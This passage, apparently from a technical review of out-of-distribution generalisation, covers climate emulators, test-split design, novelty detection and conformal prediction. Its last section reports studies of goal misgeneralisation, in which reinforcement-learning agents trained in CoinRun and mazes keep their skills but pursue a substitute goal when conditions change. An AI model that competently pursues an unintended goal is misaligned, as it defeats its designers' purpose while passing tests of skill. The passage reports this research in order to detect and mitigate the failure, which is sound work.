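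Most of the emulators also reproduced the observed cooling of the stratosphere, the layer above the one where weather occurs. In physics-based models, carbon dioxide and ozone cause this cooling, but the emulators did not receive either as input. They must have learned to predict it from something else that changed over the same years, and that relationship might not hold in the future.

### Hybrid and purely learned models

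NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that calculates large-scale air movements from the equations of physics and uses a neural network only for processes too small for its grid, such as clouds. The other models in AIMIP are purely learned. One might expect the equations to help most in unfamiliar conditions, because they still hold in a warmer climate.

The hybrid model, NeuralGCM, had no clear advantage on historical trends. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ACE2-ERA5 by running each model 37 times over the satellite era. ACE2-ERA5 matched the observed warming at different heights outside the tropics better than NeuralGCM and physics-based models did. Both ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the southwestern United States.

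The 2001–2010 test of ACE2-ERA5 was mostly within its training range, because the model had trained on earlier and later years with carbon dioxide levels on either side of those in the test. The later experiment with constant carbon dioxide showed that the model's accurate trends depended on that input. NeuralGCM does not take carbon dioxide as an input, but it still simulated about the right amount of warming over land because its equations carry heat and moisture from the oceans.

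The decade after AIMIP's training period gave an early indication of which models would fail when the oceans were warmer. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 fell furthest below the observed land temperatures in 2015–2024, by 0.85 to 1.1 K on average. The same three models cooled the land when the oceans warmed by 2 or 4 K. Of these, cBottle-1.3 would have been the hardest to identify from the training years alone, because its simulated warming was about right until 2014.

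A model may not need physics equations to respond plausibly, since DLESyM is purely learned and also warmed the land more than the ocean. But its raised inputs over land make this result hard to interpret. The comparison included only one family of hybrid models, so NeuralGCM's advantage could also come from other features of its design. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, reports that hybrid models that add learned components to physics-based ones are mostly still experimental. Linking old code to networks is awkward, and the learned parts sometimes make a simulation fail.

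### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

Past climates are a milder test than an ocean warmed by 4 K. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on a physics-based simulation of the preindustrial climate. They ran it under the conditions of 6,000 years ago, when Earth's orbit was different and sunlight was distributed differently across the seasons. The same physics-based model had simulated that period, so they could compare the emulator's output with that simulation.

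In any region, at most 0.01% of the individual temperatures and salinities fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with about twice the carbon dioxide. The test therefore used new patterns of values within that range, much like the friction fields that Meroi and colleagues used for their robot.

The emulator predicted temperature and salinity at all depths, one month at a time, from the heat and wind acting on the ocean's surface. It reproduced the pattern of the new seasons well, with a correlation of 0.87 with the physics-based simulation for changes in the seasonal temperature range in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific. But the changes were only 66% as large as in the simulation, although the emulators reproduced the seasonal range almost exactly in the climates they had trained on.

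The heat entering the ocean depends partly on the ocean's temperature, so the inputs could have contained much of the information needed to predict the ocean's state. Subel and Zanna checked this with two simpler models that predicted that state from the surface inputs, without using the ocean's previous state. For the same seasonal changes, their correlations were only 0.13 and 0.27. The emulator must therefore have learned something about how the ocean evolves. On some other measures, such as the average change in the upper tropical Pacific, one of the simpler models did as well as the emulator or better.

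The emulator failed on slow changes in deeper water. In the physics-based simulation, much of the ocean gradually cooled. Between 200 and 1,000 metres down, the emulator's correlation with the true pattern of change was 0.01. Cooling that takes a century is tiny in any one month, so missing it adds little to the training error. The same is true of the warming trend that some of AIMIP's models missed. Versions of the emulator with lower errors in the training climate did not reliably respond better to the new climate.

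Gavin argues that emulators learn correlations rather than physics and cannot yet simulate very different past climates, such as the last ice age. Subel and Zanna's emulator only had to predict the ocean's response to heat and wind that the physics-based model had already calculated for the new climate.

### Artificial conditions for training

Researchers can try to simulate conditions that real records lack, since giving more weight to rare events in training cannot help with events that are absent. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate storms stronger than any on record and adding them to the training data. Special sampling methods can steer such models towards rare events, so researchers need not simulate thousands of ordinary years to obtain one extreme storm.

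A more radical proposal, which Gavin reports from a workshop in autumn 2026, is to train atmospheric emulators with ocean temperatures that vary almost at random. Such oceans could not exist, but they would separate causes that always occur together in the real record. In ERA5, the ocean changes slowly and tomorrow's weather often resembles today's, so a network can make good forecasts by largely repeating the present state. When someone suddenly warms the ocean, the network may still predict cool air over it. If ocean temperatures jumped often during training, repeating the present state would give poor forecasts, and the network would have to learn how the air responds.

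The idea resembles domain randomisation for robots. Gavin gives no numbers because the workshop results were unpublished. Baxter and colleagues cite a related experiment by Clark and colleagues (2026), who trained an emulator on physics-based simulations in which carbon dioxide did not simply rise with time. The emulator separated the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature in a more physically consistent way.

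Artificial conditions have no observed outcomes, so the training outcomes have to come from a physics-based model, and the emulator will also learn that model's errors. For example, physics-based models overestimate recent warming high above the tropics by almost a factor of two, while several emulators trained on ERA5 come closer to the observed trend.

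## How transfer is measured and how a model's limits are detected

Several climate emulators matched the historical record well but predicted cooler land when researchers warmed the simulated oceans. Only a test under new conditions revealed this error, and such tests are easy to get wrong because information about the new condition can leak into training and an average can hide the cases where a model fails. Once a model is in use, its operators also need a way to detect conditions outside the range in which it was tested.

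### Holding out whole conditions

Suppose engineers have recorded a gearbox at five speeds and two loads. They could divide the ten conditions like this:

| | 1000 rpm | 1500 rpm | 2000 rpm | 2500 rpm | 3000 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | training | test of interpolation | training | tuning | test of extrapolation |
| High load | training | spare | test of an unseen combination | spare | spare |

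All recordings from one condition are used for the same purpose, which is training, choosing settings or testing. The engineers use the error at 2500 rpm to choose settings such as the size of the network, and they measure the error on the test conditions only once, at the end. They report the three test errors separately because the average of 2%, 5% and 40% is about 16%, which is not close to any of them.

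With tests at more speeds, a plot of the error against the distance from the nearest trained speed would show how far the monitor stays usable and whether it fails gradually or suddenly. Thousands of windows from 3000 rpm are only one test condition, so they provide little evidence about performance at 2800 or 3500 rpm.

Tuning on the test conditions can make a method look much better than it is. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training only when researchers chose the settings using the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* therefore argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that information about the test domain can also leak when a network starts from pretrained weights that already reflect similar images, or when researchers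 adapt a method to a single test domain.

Simulators make larger tests possible. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments for testing generalisation in reinforcement learning. In 21 of them, a program generates conditions, such as the layout of a game level, from a random number called a seed. If the seed is all that researchers control, they have three options:

- They can train on one seed and test on all of them. The survey found no examples of this, probably because it is so hard.
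- They can train on a small set of seeds and test on all of them. An agent that memorises its training levels will then do badly.
- They can train on all seeds except a few and test on those few. This is a weak test, because the new levels closely resemble the training levels.

A new seed changes many things at once, so none of these tests can show whether an agent copes with lower gravity specifically. Testing this requires a simulator in which researchers can set each factor separately. During training, they can fix a factor at one value, give it a few values or let it vary over a range, and then test the agent inside or outside that range. The test gets harder as more factors are set outside their training ranges. It is also harder if gravity and friction never vary at the same time during training, because the agent then has no examples of how they combine.

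### Near-copies on both sides of a split

Han and colleagues use windows of 1,024 readings that start 64 readings apart, so neighbouring windows share 94% of their readings. A 60-second recording at 12,800 readings a second gives 11,985 windows, but only 750 would fit without overlapping.

The overlap does no harm if each recording goes entirely to training or entirely to testing. But if a random split puts 80% of the windows in the training set, 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour there. A program that only looked up the most similar training window could then score very well without having learned anything general about faults.

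If engineers have to divide a single recording, they can train on the first part, test on the last part, and discard the 15 windows in between so that no reading appears in both. Both parts still come from the same machine at the same speed, so the test covers only conditions the model was trained on.

Research on machine health commonly tests models within the conditions they were trained on. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies of methods that combine data with physical knowledge. Most of the evidence for generalisation came from conditions that the training data spanned. The studies almost never deliberately tested new conditions, and the review concludes that claims about performance under such conditions remain largely unsubstantiated. The review covers only physics-informed methods, but one might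 have expected these studies to test extrapolation more often, since improving it is one of the main reasons for using physics.

Braun and colleagues also describe a form of data leakage specific to this field. One study fitted the parameters of two material-fatigue laws to its complete dataset before dividing the data into training and test sets. The laws therefore contained information from the test data, which gave the physics-informed model an unfair advantage over the purely data-driven ones. Other studies add simulated recordings from a wider range of conditions. This can be useful, but a comparison with a network that never received those recordings partly measures the effect of broader training data rather than a better ability to extrapolate.

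### Accuracy on the line

Engineers often have to choose a model before they have any labelled data from the new condition. They could pick the one that does best under the old conditions, and in many image datasets this works. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. The points usually lay close to a line of the form

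Φ⁻¹(A_new) = m · Φ⁻¹(A_old) + b

Here A_old and A_new are the accuracies on the old and new data, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If m is 1 and b is −0.5, models with 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy on the old data score about 78%, 87% and 97% on the new data.

The table shows how much of the variation between models the line explains. A value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

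| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | A newly collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, using more training data, training for longer or changing a network's size moved models along the line relating accuracy in the old condition to accuracy in the new one. More data from the old condition therefore helped in the new one, but only as much as any other change that raised accuracy in the old condition by the same amount.

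The line alone does not give the accuracy in a new condition, because finding its slope m and intercept b requires labelled data from that condition. Some shifts have no clear line. In a test on breast tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Strong data augmentation narrowed this spread but did not remove it.

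The line can even slope downwards, meaning that accuracy in the new condition falls as accuracy in the old one rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. A shortcut that works only in the old condition can have the same effect. For example, a gearbox monitor that recognises faults partly by the hum of one test rig would gain accuracy on that rig and lose it elsewhere.

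An upward line can also hide a downward one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Two hypothetical monitors show how this can happen:

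| | Old condition | New condition, 60% of windows | New condition, other 40% | New condition, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| Monitor B | 95% | 92% | 60% | 79% |

B is better on average in both conditions, but worse on 40% of the new windows. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a real case in which chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A search for examples that break the trend will tend to find some by chance. The researchers respond that their groups are coherent in meaning, and they also separated out examples that were simply hard to classify.

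*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to the test sets. If a shortcut still works in the new domain, the accuracy of a model that relies on it does not fall there, and the line appears. The paper's audit found the line in most leading test sets, which suggests that they do not test for harmful shortcuts. This is another possible explanation of why ordinary training was so hard to beat on DomainBed, since most of those datasets may not penalise the mistakes that the other methods are designed to prevent.

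Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a high correlation between two test scores is weak evidence of robustness. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) corrects for this by predicting each new-domain score from the model's accuracy in the old domain and comparing only the differences between actual and predicted scores. *STAMP* (2026) applies a similar correction to a score that ranks models without using data from the new condition. Across 27 image classifiers and five test sets, the score's rank correlation with true accuracy was at least 0.905. After correcting for ImageNet accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.949 on the mildest shift to 0.662 on the most severe.

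### Recognising a new condition

When a sensor measures the operating condition, a program can compare that measurement with the conditions in which engineers have tested the model. If a gearbox runs at 3000 rpm but the tests only went up to 2000 rpm, the program can raise an alarm regardless of the network's output.

Tests can also reveal dangerous regions within the range. O'Brien (2022), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, trained a network to move a simulated robot to a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Harmful failures occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, and harmless failures only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less. Adding a safety function, which is logic outside the network that uses the context, cut harmful failures from 5.47% to 0.007% without improving the network itself.

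If no sensor measures the condition, the inputs may still show that it is new. A common detector works as follows:

1. The network turns each training input into a list of features.
2. For a new input, the detector computes the distance from its features to those of the nearest training inputs.
3. Engineers set a threshold that, for example, 95% of held-out inputs from trained conditions stay below.
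4. The detector flags any input above the threshold as new.

A single input often isn't enough, so *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, by Müller and colleagues, applies the same steps to a summary of a set of inputs from one condition. They tested it on coloured digits that the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time. The background colour gave the right label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training conditions, but only 10% of the time in the third condition.

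An image of a 3 on either background can occur in all three conditions, so one image gives almost no information about which condition it comes from. But given a set of images, the detector can identify that the colour previously paired with low digits now appears mostly with high ones.

The researchers used the detector to choose between an ordinary network that relied on colour and a model that relied only on shape. They assumed that the shape model was already available. When the detector flagged a new condition, the shape model made the prediction.

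| Model | Accuracy, trained conditions | Accuracy, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Choosing between the two models based on sets of images kept nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy in trained conditions and all of the shape model's accuracy in the new one. The results for choosing based on a single image imply that this detector flagged only about 6% of the images with reversed colours, barely more than its false alarm rate.

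The two detectors differed just as much on the bicycle rentals, where the network had trained on every season except winter. The chance that a winter case would get a higher novelty score than a familiar one was 58.2% with single inputs and 100% with sets, compared with 50% for a useless detector. But the network had no better model for winter to switch to, so the detector could only warn that the network's predictions were unreliable.

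Similarity to the training data is an unreliable guide to whether a network will make errors. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested 50 versions of a network on several sets of radar images and calculated, for each version, the share of images whose features lay close to the training data. Versions with a higher share were significantly more accurate on only one of the datasets, and the correlation there was weak, at 0.30 to 0.36. A detector that uses only inputs also cannot detect a change in p(y | x) if the inputs stay the same. For example, if a healthy gear of a new type vibrates exactly as a worn gear of the old type did, its features will look familiar and the diagnosis will be wrong.

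### Disagreement between models

Another warning sign is disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well. The rules that fitted the motor's torque data exactly gave very different torques at an inertia absent from that data, so the data do not determine the torque there. Engineers train several networks from different starting weights and raise an alarm when their outputs differ too much.

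Agreement can also help estimate accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting models' performance on new data. On PACS, the dataset of objects in four image styles, predictions based on agreement had a rank correlation with true performance of 0.68 to 0.92, depending on the type of object. They were the best of the five methods for five of the seven types. But the methods in the benchmark failed on datasets where a misleading feature strongly correlated with the label. If all the models rely on the same background, for example, they will agree on the same wrong answer.

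Networks with the same architecture and training data often make the same errors. For example, ReLU networks trained on the shaft's force all tend to extrapolate in a straight line and predict too little force at higher speeds. The five weather networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken at first, so comparing their forecasts would have given no warning.

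A classifier's own confidence can be even less useful. For two classes, a network usually converts the difference d between its two scores into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

At d = 2, the network is 88% confident. If the input doubles in size and the scores grow in proportion, as they do in a ReLU network without biases, d becomes 4 and the confidence rises to 98%. At five times the original size, d is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although the network has no additional evidence for its answer. Other networks' predictions move towards a cautious constant on unfamiliar inputs, but engineers cannot rely on low confidence to identify them.

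### Why conformal guarantees weaken

Conformal prediction gives a network's outputs a margin of error with a guaranteed success rate. For a rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside 99 labelled examples that play no part in training.
2. They compute the size of the network's error on each and sort the errors.
3. They take the 90th smallest error, q.
4. For each new input, they report the network's prediction plus or minus q.

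If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that the error is no larger than q is at least 90%. This holds even for an inaccurate network, although its margin will be wide.

The guarantee does not hold after a shift, because errors under the new condition can be larger than any of the 99. For example, one shaft network is made of straight pieces that join every 0.5 units of speed. Its error is at most 0.0625 at speeds up to 2, so a margin computed from those speeds cannot be larger than 0.0625. At a speed of 4, the network would predict a force between about 10.94 and 11.06, while the true force is 16. The margin is as narrow as before, so the prediction looks reliable.

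If the plant runs at trained settings 70% of the time and at a new speed for the rest, the guaranteed success rate falls from 90% to 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. Under covariate shift, engineers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more common in the new data, provided they know how much more common those examples are. Reweighting cannot help at 3000 rpm if there are no calibration examples from that speed.

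A guarantee for new conditions has to treat each condition as a single example. Suppose engineers hold out n conditions and measure the network's average error in each. If the next condition comes from the same random process, the chance that its average error exceeds all n measured errors is at most 1/(n + 1). With four held-out conditions, the next error therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the largest measured one. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine conditions. The guarantee also fails if engineers deliberately raise the speed above that of every held-out condition, because the new condition no longer comes from the same random process.

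### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

An agent that fails in a new condition may visibly stumble or get stuck, or it may keep its skills but use them for something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin.

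During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent still acts competently in the new condition but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always been rewarded together in training, so the rewards could not be used to tell the two goals apart, just as the climate record could not be used to separate the effects of warm oceans and carbon dioxide.

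Other games produced similar results. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time when later tested with both. Another agent was trained where keys were scarce and was rewarded only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

A test of skill alone would not reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent could pass any test of jumping, avoiding enemies and finishing levels. Even the share of coins it collects can mislead, because an agent heading right will run into many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that this small difference may come from the standard agent's skill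 at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, with the coin visible behind it, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. A useful test has to separate the intended goal from the alternatives and record which one the agent reaches.

Varying the coin's position in training reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Varying only the layout had not been enough, since the original agent had also trained on a great many layouts.

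In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and only 0.5% of training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.005 on average, so training that stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible can produce this agent. In use, every level might distinguish the two goals, and the agent could then lose almost all the available reward.

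Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets, is highest. If an agent ignores the coin, levels with the coin in an unusual place have high regret, so training concentrates on them. The researchers proved that if this process brings the highest regret to within 0.01 of the lowest achievable value, the agent will also be within 0.01 of the best possible reward on any mix of levels. In simulated grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than domain randomisation, but they did not always prevent the failure. The approach also requires a simulator that can produce the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

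An agent could instead ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun and found that it consistently improved performance. But the methods that triggered requests based on the agent's internal state did so only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. The coin's position had never mattered during training, so a method that relied on the internal state could not detect that the coin had moved.
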